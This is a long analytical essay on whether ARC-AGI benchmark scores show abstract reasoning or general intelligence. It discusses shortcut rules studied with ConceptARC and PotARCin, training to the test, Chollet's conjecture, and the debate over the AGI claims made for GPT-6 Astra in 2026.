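Suppose the orange square in the falling-shape puzzle is already on the bottom row. One solver infers that the biggest shape falls, and moves the purple zigzag down until it touches the square. Another infers that every shape with more than three cells falls. It also moves the zigzag down, and leaves the square in place because it can't fall any further. Both draw the same correct grid, but the second solver gets it right only because the square happened to start at the bottom.

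Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If many correct answers came from coincidences like this one, the puzzles would have low construct validity as a test of abstract reasoning, no matter how carefully ARC Prize kept them secret.

### The rules behind correct grids

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such coincidences by asking models to state a rule as well as draw a grid. They used ConceptARC, a 2023 collection of 480 puzzles in Chollet's format. Each puzzle focuses on one of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside or same and different, and the designers intended the puzzles to be fairly easy for people.

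The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with one attempt per puzzle. In some runs they got the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, as in ARC Prize's own tests. In others they got pictures, as people do. Beger and colleagues also varied whether the models could write and run Python code, and ran o3 at two levels of reasoning effort. The shares of correct grids were as follows:

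| Solver | Text | Text, with code | Pictures | Pictures, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 68.3% | 67.9% | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium effort | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium effort | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | | | 73% | |

With text, o3 scored higher with more effort but not with code. With pictures, extra effort alone didn't help, but code raised its score a lot, probably because o3 could run image-processing software. Claude's 60.2% understates its ability, because it would have scored 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format had counted.

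One researcher graded each stated rule and a second reviewed the grade. A rule was "intended" if it captured the concept the designers had in mind, "unintended" if it fitted the worked examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit them. When four graders independently rated a sample of 192 rules, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The colours are labelled with arbitrary digits, and Claude instead sorted the digits that appeared least often and chose the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle.

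For correct grids, the rules broke down as follows. The models' figures are for text with code at medium effort.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Missing or too unclear to grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or unclear. If all of those people had used unintended or incorrect rules, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since only 9% of the human rules researchers could grade were unintended or incorrect, but the real gap may be smaller than 20 points.

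A model's stated rule may also differ from the way it found the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid the model had drawn in over 90% of cases, including cases where the grid was wrong. This makes the rules a reasonable guide to the models' methods, though a model could have found the grid another way and made up a matching rule afterwards. The rules also varied between runs. When the models attempted 48 of the puzzles two more times, only a little over half of the rules got the same grade all three times, although the overall percentages were stable.

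When o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was right about 96% of the time, compared with only about 55% when it stated an unintended rule. Checking only the final grid therefore catches many shortcuts, but far from all.

Extra reasoning effort made o3 more accurate without making its rules much more abstract. On text without code, going from low to medium effort raised its score by about nine points, but more than half of the gain came from correct grids paired with unintended or incorrect rules. These were single runs, so chance may explain part of the result.

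When the puzzles were shown as pictures, by contrast, the scores understated how well the models grasped the rules. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often got the size of the grid wrong or put a shape slightly out of place, which are failures of vision more than of abstraction.

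Because so many shortcuts relied on the digits, Beger and colleagues also replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&". In two runs on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, GPT-5.2 averaged 79% with digits and 65% with symbols. On the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it averaged 23% with digits and 15% with symbols. The puzzles' rules had not changed, so someone who understood them should have done equally well. Beger and colleagues suspect that the model had trained on ARC puzzles in digit form. But tables of numbers are far more common in language models' training data than tables of punctuation marks, so the symbols may have been harder to read. Testing both forms on number grids unrelated to ARC would help distinguish these explanations.

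### Can a model reuse the rule?

Someone who understands that the biggest shape falls can do more with this rule than draw one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, created five further tasks for each of the 400 public training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. For the falling-shape puzzle, a model would have to:

- write a program that applies the rule to any grid of this type
- look at five new pairs and decide whether each one follows the rule, with no mistakes
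- make up a new pair that follows the rule
- repair a faulty pair, such as one in which the zigzag stops a row too high, without changing too much of it
- draw a "before" grid that would lead to a given "after" grid

Software marks all the answers, partly using Moffitt's puzzle generators. The benchmark also includes P-ARC, a set of 50 new puzzles that the researchers designed by hand and judged to be between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. They tested five models, mostly at low reasoning effort, and ran each test twice:

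| Model | Public puzzles: ordinary grid | Public puzzles: all five tasks | P-ARC: ordinary grid | P-ARC: all five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Much of GPT-5.4's drop from 84% to 47% occurs because the lower score counts only puzzles on which the model passed every task. A model that passed each of five unrelated tasks 80% of the time would pass all five only 33% of the time. On the public puzzles, GPT-5.4's scores for the separate tasks ranged from 74% to 85%, not far below its score for ordinary grids.

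Beger and colleagues examined this using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every task. The model failed at least once 25.5% of the time when given each of the five tasks once, and 20.2% of the time when given a single task five times. Varying the task exposed some extra failures, but most failures seem to come from general unreliability rather than from being able to use a rule in one way but not another.

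They also argue that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. In some cases, a model had written a program that solved all of a puzzle's own examples, but the model then gave a wrong answer to another task. The program disagreed with that answer 79% of the time. A correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer, so the figure shows little more than that the answers were wrong.

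The published counts imply that, on the public puzzles, models that had written a correct program still misjudged 7% of the pairs they had to assess, created a faulty pair 16% of the time, and got the "before" grid wrong 10% of the time. Each task began a new session, so a model could not look back at its program and may have inferred a different rule the second time.

The results do show that ordinary scores are incomplete. Kimi K2.5 was 24 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary grids but did about equally well on all five tasks. The models were also poor at spotting human mistakes. On P-ARC, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong grids made by people, but almost none of those produced by software. Some of the human grids may follow another rule that fits the examples, and the researchers acknowledge that this would make the label "wrong" debatable.

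There was no formal human study, so it is unclear how many people would pass all five tasks. Someone who solves a puzzle easily might still make a mistake when drawing a new pair or checking five others. The researchers kept a puzzle in P-ARC if at least one colleague, usually out of two or three, could solve it in its ordinary form.

### An earlier dispute about letters

Researchers had a similar argument about letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced as a simple way to study how people make analogies. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what should "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m".

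In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave problems like this to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of problem, although nobody had trained it for the test. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from its general training.

But the alphabet appears in order in countless documents, so GPT-3 may have relied on familiar sequences. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore used made-up alphabets. If "m" and "e" swap places, for instance, "e" comes after "l", so "i j k l" should become "i j k e". They moved between 2 and 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the problems to 263 people and three GPT models, the newest being GPT-4. On simple problems, people remained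 accurate, but the models became much less accurate. The difference was smaller on complex problems because both people and models did badly even with the normal alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell found the same weakness in puzzles that ask for the missing number in a grid. The models did much worse when the missing number was not in the bottom right corner, but people did not. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to the models or people, unlike in the later test of GPT-5.2 on ARC puzzles.

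Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already replied to an earlier version of these results in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that an altered alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the model has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write code to look up the positions, it did about as well as people. Its mistakes were also fairly similar to human ones, since 46% of them followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of people's.

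Counting may well have been part of the problem, but the experiment can't show how large a part. GPT-4 was told to give only an answer when it worked without code, but with code it usually reasoned at length first, which could have helped on its own. Lewis and Mitchell also found that the models could generally name the next letter in a made-up alphabet when asked directly, so counting is a weaker explanation for mistakes on problems that need only the next letter.

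There seem to be no published results on altered alphabets for the leading models of 2026. A review from May, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), still relies on the results for GPT-3 to GPT-4. In September, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reported tests of two small models, but with the normal alphabet. After two examples, both could usually replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. When the rule was to replace the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet, one of them, a Google Gemma model, got that letter right only 24% of the time. Leading models can now reason at length and run code, so GPT-4's difficulty with altered alphabets probably matters less for them.

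### Practising for the test

Lewis and Mitchell changed the alphabet because a model that does well on a familiar kind of problem may still fail on an unfamiliar one. ARC puzzles have also become familiar, since the public ones have been online for years. Moffitt notes that the whole ARC-AGI-1 training set would fit on a floppy disk, so including it adds almost nothing to the size of a model's training data. According to Beger and colleagues, o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were reportedly trained on it. The rules allow this, because ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training.

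Developers can also produce similar material in bulk, as NVARC did for the 2025 competition. Besides Moffitt's generators, they can use BARC, which alters and recombines known puzzles into many thousands of new ones.

ARC Prize found a sign of this familiarity when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours. Chollet and colleagues report that the model's reasoning still included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." In ARC puzzles, 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta, so the model had evidently learned the format. This doesn't show that it had seen any of the secret puzzles. ARC Prize believes that such knowledge helps models solve the puzzles, but does not know how much, or whether the companies intended it.

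Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, though this protection is weaker for the semi-private set than for the private one. Developers can still train models on similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues now accept that a model can "overfit" even to a well-designed secret test if the public puzzles are similar enough to the secret ones and the model has trained on plenty of similar material.

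Suppose a company writes generators for a thousand grid rules, in which shapes fall, rise, change colour, fill holes or copy one another. It combines the rules in pairs and trains a model on millions of the resulting puzzles. In one of the secret test puzzles, the biggest shape falls and takes the colour of whatever it lands on. This exact puzzle was not in the training data, so the test has not leaked, but the developers had thought of both falling and changing colour and had trained the model to combine rules.

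The developers have never seen the secret puzzle, but they have already done much of the work of solving it. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of developer-aware generalisation and would add little to the model's score under Chollet's formula. The model has shown something closer to local than to broad generalisation.

Some preparation is reasonable, since people also get instructions and have usually seen some kind of puzzle before. AI systems and people differ in how much preparation they get, but outsiders can't measure the difference because companies rarely publish full details of their training data.

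Scores on new puzzles give a rough idea of how much preparation matters. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64% of the new P-ARC puzzles with one attempt at each. With two attempts, it had scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2. If P-ARC is between them in difficulty, 64% is only slightly lower than expected. GPT-5.4 dropped much further, from 84% on the public training puzzles to 31% on P-ARC. Some of that drop must be due to P-ARC's harder puzzles, so it doesn't measure how much practice had helped.

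Changing the format is probably a better defence than adding more secret puzzles, because it makes more of the developers' preparation useless. ARC Prize did this by switching to games in ARC-AGI-3. But developers can study the 25 public games and make others like them, so the benefit will probably shrink over time.

### In defence of the scores

Defenders of the scores can point out that an unintended rule may still be correct. Many rules fit any set of examples, and Beger and colleagues say they do not consider the unintended ones wrong. A model that receives digits can identify the highest digit as easily as a person can identify the biggest shape. Nobody has tested people on the digit version of ConceptARC, and they might use number patterns too.

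The intended rule still matters. At least one person stated it for 476 of the 480 ConceptARC puzzles, which suggests that it comes naturally to people, and people who teach by example rely on the learner to generalise roughly as they would. A clerk who sees three expense claims, of which only the largest needed a manager's signature, will probably guess that large claims need one. A machine might instead learn that claims with an even reference number need one. Both rules fit the three claims, but the machine's rule would soon let large claims through unsigned and send small ones to the manager.

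Comparing people with models is also difficult because people may solve a puzzle correctly and then describe the rule too vaguely to grade, whereas language models describe what they have done fluently. A test of stated rules therefore partly measures skill with words, which probably favours the models.

A better defence is that unintended rules that happen to give the right grid can't explain very high scores. About 45% of o3's unintended rules led to a wrong grid. If the same were true of newer models, a model that got 5% of puzzles wrong, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-2, could have used such rules on at most about 11% of them. Models get two attempts at those puzzles, which could raise the limit to about 25% if the second attempt was an independent guess. This rough estimate suggests that most of Astra's correct answers came from rules that work on new grids. It doesn't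 show whether Astra worked out those rules from the examples or had practised them beforehand.

None of these experiments included the strongest models from mid-2026 or later, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and no one appears to have repeated them on those models. The ConceptARC study tested models from 2025, none of them at high effort. PotARCin tested models from early 2026, mostly at low effort, and effort can change its scores substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tasks on 37.6% of the public puzzles when it could reason at length and on 21.8% when it could not.

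Newer models would therefore probably do better on PotARCin, though they might still use shortcuts. Astra's compact notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that it forms explicit rules about how a game works, but nobody has graded those rules as Beger and colleagues graded the ones for ConceptARC. Running a new model on ConceptARC takes only 480 requests per setting. Grading the model's rules is slower because the researchers know of no software that can do it reliably.

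## Does passing such a test show general intelligence?

Even if GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games for itself, it may not have general intelligence. Passing could be sufficient for general intelligence, meaning that every machine with a high enough score has it. The ability to pass could be necessary, meaning that every machine with general intelligence has that ability. A condition can be necessary without being sufficient, as good eyesight is for driving. A pass could also be evidence that makes general intelligence more likely without proving it.

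### Chollet's conjecture of 2019

Chollet came close to claiming that passing his test would show general intelligence. He conjectured that if a machine solved his puzzles as well as people do, anyone could program it with a handful of demonstrations to do "a wide range of human-relatable tasks". For example, an office manager could show it three completed expense claims and have it process the rest. He called the idea "highly speculative" and said it might be entirely wrong, especially if the puzzles could be solved by shortcuts that required no intelligence.

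He gave two reasons for it. People who do well on intelligence tests, which resemble his puzzles, also tend to do well at other mental work. And a machine that started with the same core knowledge as people should be able to learn roughly the same range of things.

The evidence about intelligence tests comes only from people, and a machine can have a skill without the general ability that people use to learn it. Chollet raises this objection to chess programs, and it applies here too. His conjecture avoids the objection only if solving the puzzles requires a general ability to learn. But Cognizant's small network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, compared with 60% for the average crowd worker, and it cannot read an expense claim because its vocabulary has only 14 symbols.

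The argument about core knowledge has a different problem, which is that none of the machines with human-level scores had the knowledge Chollet had in mind. Cognizant's network has knowledge only of grids, while the large language models have far more knowledge than any person. A machine with just core knowledge might still be as versatile as he hoped, but nobody has built one that solves the puzzles at a human level.

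Large language models come closest to what Chollet predicted, since people can get them to do many kinds of tasks by giving them a few examples. But they could do this before they were good at his ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cited this ability in 2023 as a reason to call language models AGI, the best score on the puzzles was still about a third.

Models that scored well on the puzzles still had large weaknesses elsewhere. An assessment of OpenAI's o3 in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* calls the model's performance "a remarkable achievement" but notes that it relied on examples of reasoning labelled by human experts. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* cites o3's score of 1–2% on ARC-AGI-2, though the version OpenAI released was weaker than the preview that had matched people on ARC-AGI-1.

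Newer models are a better test of the conjecture. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 17.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.5% and 18.1%. OpenAI gives no human score for AutomationBench, and its tasks may not come with demonstrations, so these results test the conjecture only indirectly. Cognizant's network is a more direct counterexample, at least if "human-level" means the level of an average person.

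### Earlier tests that machines passed

Machines had solved intelligence-test problems long before ARC. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans's program ANALOGY could solve geometric analogies but nothing else. ARC's puzzles resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s in which the solver picks the missing piece of a pattern. In 1990 the psychologists Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell described two programs that solved Raven's problems. One did about as well as a typical student in their sample, and the other about as well as the best. The psychologists had given both programs descriptions of the shapes and the kinds of rule to look for. They wrote the programs to explain how people solve the test, and the programs had no wider ability.

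Chollet compares his conjecture with Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would bring progress in many other mental abilities. Deep Blue's victory did not bring that wider progress.

These cases show that a high score on one kind of task isn't sufficient for general intelligence, but they don't show that Astra lacks it. ANALOGY, the Raven programs and Deep Blue could each do only one kind of task, while Astra can write software, use a computer and improve results in mathematics. The case that Astra is generally intelligent depends on that breadth as well as on its ARC scores.

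### Can a machine be an AGI and still fail?

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to show that a very capable machine could fail ARC-AGI-3. It scored 7.8% on the test's games, yet OpenAI credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, an open problem since the 1970s. The conjecture states that if a network stays connected when any single link is removed, one can always choose loops that together use every link exactly twice.

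Sol probably scored below the average human tester in large part because of its memory. On the public games, preserving its reasoning and summarising its history cut the gap from 35 points to 10, based on OpenAI's estimate that the average human tester scored 48%.

The remaining ten points could reflect a real weakness. Sol was trained on a great deal of mathematics, and a proof can draw on known methods, but the games give no instructions and leave out most familiar material. OpenAI notes that Sol also won a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after Sol's training data ended. This is only limited evidence of fast learning, because the game is a sequel and the effects of its cards are written on them.

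The ten-point gap is also too small to show that Sol lacked general intelligence. If the average person scores 48%, many people must score less, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence, so general intelligence can't require a score near 100%. Any minimum would have to be low enough for most people to reach, and Sol with its memory intact might reach it. Sol's 7.8% is good evidence that a model can do research-level mathematics while failing at simple games under particular conditions, but much weaker evidence that the two abilities are independent.

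ARC Prize treats the games as a necessary step, since it expects a future AGI to solve them even with the Standard harness. By that rule, Astra's score of 62.7% was not a full pass.

Some people would question whether fast learning is necessary. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Chollet why a model has to cope with unfamiliar tasks if its training covers everything people do. Such a model could do any existing job, which might meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. But it would depend on its makers for new data whenever the world changed, like the imaginary office machine that needs thousands of examples of each new expense claim.

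### What a high score predicts

Passing a test can be useful evidence of general intelligence even if it is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. Chollet proposed large studies of people to find out what scores on his puzzles predicted and, once machines could solve the puzzles, studies of how useful those machines were in practice. No such study of machines appears to have been published.

A study of people alone would not settle whether passing such a test shows general intelligence in a machine. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, probably in part because all human brains develop in a similar way and people use the same abilities to learn many skills. But developers can improve one skill in a machine and neglect the rest. Similarly, grip strength is a fairly good sign of general fitness in people, but a workshop clamp's strong grip doesn't show that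 it can do anything else.

Comparing models released months apart can also mislead, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are more suitable because both have ARC-AGI-3 scores from July 2026. The table adds Astra and combines scores from ARC Prize and OpenAI:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 30.2% | 62.7% |
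| Professional tasks (AutomationBench) | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.0) | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 37.3% | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0% | 73.2% | 97.6% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 94.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Reverse-engineering software (SRE-Bench) | 55.9% | 12.5% | 88.0% |
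| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 60.9 | 63.1 | 61.2 |

OpenAI's announcement includes scores for all three models on 18 capability benchmarks outside the ARC series. Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but it beat Sol on only 11 of the 18. Opus 5 led on every test of coding and computer use, while Sol led in research-level mathematics, health and every test of cybersecurity. This fits the idea that ARC-AGI-3 measures the ability to act step by step in an unfamiliar setting more than it measures general ability. But three models are far too few to establish a correlation, and OpenAI chose the benchmarks. TNW reports that the company changed five figures in the announcement after publishing it, one by almost ten points.

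Astra had the best score of the three on 15 of the 18, though some independent results were less impressive. According to TNW, in tests by the company Artificial Analysis it made fewer factual errors than Sol and did better at long knowledge-work tasks, but did worse at banking support, scientific programming and a set of tasks weighted by economic value. Its overall score on the company's Intelligence Index was about the same as Sol's and lower than Claude Fable 5.1's. Artificial Analysis then made the index harder, and Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first on the 7 September version. Whether ARC-AGI-3 scores appear to track general ability can therefore depend on which other test they are compared with, or even on which version of that test.

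There is even less evidence from real work. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, contrasts Astra's result with a study in which AI agents worked as researchers for six days, each with a budget of $3,000. The agents reviewed literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. Their papers received "reject" and "strong reject" scores. Since the study came out before Astra, the agents must have used earlier models, none of which had an official ARC-AGI-3 score much above 30%. Their failure therefore doesn't show that Astra's ability in the games is useless for research. Repeating the study with Astra would be a better test.

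How much a pass shows also depends on how easily a machine without general intelligence could pass. Suppose an observer gives a new model a 10% chance of being an AGI before seeing its score, and an AGI would pass 95% of the time. If only 5% of other models pass, a pass raises the estimate to 68%. If developers have trained those other models for the test and 60% of them pass, a pass raises the estimate to only 15%. A failure would lower the estimate to about 1% in both cases. Failing such a test can therefore be more informative than passing it, if the machine had a fair chance.

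Chollet expected developers to train for ARC-AGI-3. In February 2026, according to a Hacker News discussion that quotes him, he forecast that models would saturate the benchmark in about a year and that scores would "go up fast" if big laboratories targeted it. Astra took just over five months from the launch. OpenAI says the two memory settings it used do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement doesn't cover Astra's training. Since outsiders don't know how much similar material Astra trained on, they can't tell whether its score is closer to the 68% case or the 15% one.

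### The AGI claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman guessed that if people were asked in a few years when AGI was created, they would say around now, and he said of Astra, "I think it might be about this model." Axios reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI and ended his briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Besides the games, he stressed how quickly Astra could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*.

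Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further three days later and posted, "AGI has arrived." Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", though he also suggested that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

ARC Prize praised the result without concluding that it showed general intelligence. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" and said it marked a step change in how efficiently models learn. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. These statements are compatible because matching people on the benchmark's games is a much smaller achievement than matching them in everything they can learn.

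ARC Prize is cautious mainly because the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike much of the real world. The games also test only some kinds of learning. Gurevich notes that an efficient learner can apply knowledge from earlier tasks to new ones. ARC-AGI-3 players have to do this from level to level, but their score does not depend on applying what they learned in one game to another.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, was impressed at first. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him as saying that Astra appeared to be "a genuine advance". He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra wrote such models as it played. Whether this proves him right depends on what he meant, since Astra is still a neural network even if it writes symbols in its notes.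 Critics of his view could see it as evidence that a neural network can produce symbolic models without a separate symbolic system.

Marcus was harsher about Huang. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Two Australian researchers doubted that a benchmark could settle whether a system is AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, and that there will probably never be a single test of AGI. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised OpenAI's definitions. She said that "economically valuable work" depends on wages, institutions and what societies choose to reward, and that "generally smarter than humans" does not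 specify which humans or at what. She concluded that no definition was stable enough to support the claim that Astra was AGI, though her argument equally undermines certainty that it isn't.

### The residual gap

ARC Prize decides differently when AGI has arrived. It describes its benchmark series as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* quotes a similar statement from April 2025, in which the foundation said it built benchmarks around "what's easy for humans and hard for AI". When o3 did well in December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will be here when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

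On this view, no fixed benchmark can show that a machine is an AGI. Designers look for a task that people can do easily and machines can't, and build a test around it. When machines pass the test, the designers look for another such task.

One way to judge the gap between machines and people is to measure how long machines take to catch up on a new test. They took about five years to pass the average person on ARC-AGI-1, 11 months on ARC-AGI-2 and just over five months on ARC-AGI-3. If models began to pass new tests on the day of release, it would be hard to argue that much of a gap remained. But the shorter times may partly reflect larger budgets and more deliberate preparation. The three benchmarks also come from the same designers and cover only a few of the things people find easy.

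The residual-gap view has no obvious stopping point, because when designers fail to find a suitable task, the gap may have closed or they may have run out of ideas. Walsh told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Tying shoelaces would qualify if physical tasks counted, so anyone using this standard has to decide whether AGI needs a body. A gap can also have a mundane cause. In the ConceptARC study, models that understood a rule often failed to draw the grid because they had misread the picture.

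Setting the terms in advance would help. For example, ARC Prize could give a hundred designers six months to find tasks that most untrained adults solve at the first attempt and the leading model does not. If they found none, ARC Prize would have to accept that the gap had closed for that kind of task. The model might still not meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI, because it may have needed training on vastly more data than a person needs to solve the tasks.

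### Have the goalposts moved?

Whenever machines do well on one test, a harder one appears, which critics can easily see as moving the goalposts. ARC Prize and Chollet have also made statements that could reasonably have led readers to expect a pass to mean a great deal. In 2019 Chollet wrote that his puzzles enabled "fair general intelligence comparisons" between AI and people. When ARC Prize launched in June 2024, the organisers wrote that a solution would at least open up a completely new way of programming, and that they believed it was on the critical path to AGI. In 2026 Semafor reported that the foundation had said ARC-AGI-3 would provide a warning when true AGI arrived.

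But none of them says that a machine that passes is an AGI. ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, months before o3's result, that a machine able to adapt to novelty and learn new skills efficiently would be "on the path to AGI". The original paper described the puzzles as a work in progress with known weaknesses. Chollet and his collaborators started on ARC-AGI-2 about three years before o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1.

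Chollet did change his view of how much a pass would show. In January 2025, a few weeks after o3's result, he called ARC-AGI-1 the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible. He wrote that passing it showed that a system had some fluid intelligence but revealed little about how close it was to human intelligence. This claims much less than his earlier conjecture of a machine that anyone could teach a wide range of tasks with a few demonstrations. Giving up that conjecture was reasonable, since he had called it speculative and said that progress on the puzzles would test it. His defence would be stronger if he had set out the more modest interpretation as clearly before o3's result.

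The accusation of moving the goalposts is therefore fair when applied to the publicity, but not to AGI itself. The reply that each test was only a necessary step also has a weakness, because nobody has shown that the steps are necessary. Sol's work in mathematics gives some reason to doubt that they are.

Forrester makes the same charge against Marcus, who helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but later pointed to ten requirements from a bet he had made. Forrester considers several of these closer to superintelligence than to AGI. If he is right, the complaint is justified, but it hardly affects the verdict on Astra. Marcus could have rejected Huang's claim without changing definitions, because the earlier definition requires long-term memory storage, which Astra did not show in the games.

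A company that announces AGI without defining it can also make the standard easier by choosing one its latest model meets. Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. This financial motive is a reason to ask for a definition before accepting the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

### What the next benchmark might test

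In its September post on Astra, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself. It did not name a new benchmark or give a release date for one.

Testing innovation would address the complaint that the games are closed-ended, because an inventor has to decide what is worth making as well as how to make it. But neither innovation nor self-improvement fits the residual-gap idea very well. Most untrained adults can solve a grid puzzle or learn a simple game, but very few can improve an AI system. If people can't do a task easily, a machine's failure at it doesn't show a gap between the machine and an ordinary person. A test of self-improvement might be better evidence of how quickly AI will advance than of whether it has reached human level.

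Two of Chollet's suggestions from 2019 would stay closer to his original aim. In one, developers train a system on a known game, and an independent examiner gives it secret variants with different rules. The score depends on how much experience the system needs to become good at each variant. A system trained on *Dota 2* might have to learn *League of Legends* or master characters it has never played.

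In the other, a "teacher" program keeps inventing tasks that are new and difficult for the system but solvable. Chollet wanted the teacher to draw on a complex outside source, such as the real world, because developers could otherwise work out how it generated tasks and prepare for them. The designers would still have to check that people found the tasks easy, which would be difficult if the program invented them faster than people could try them.
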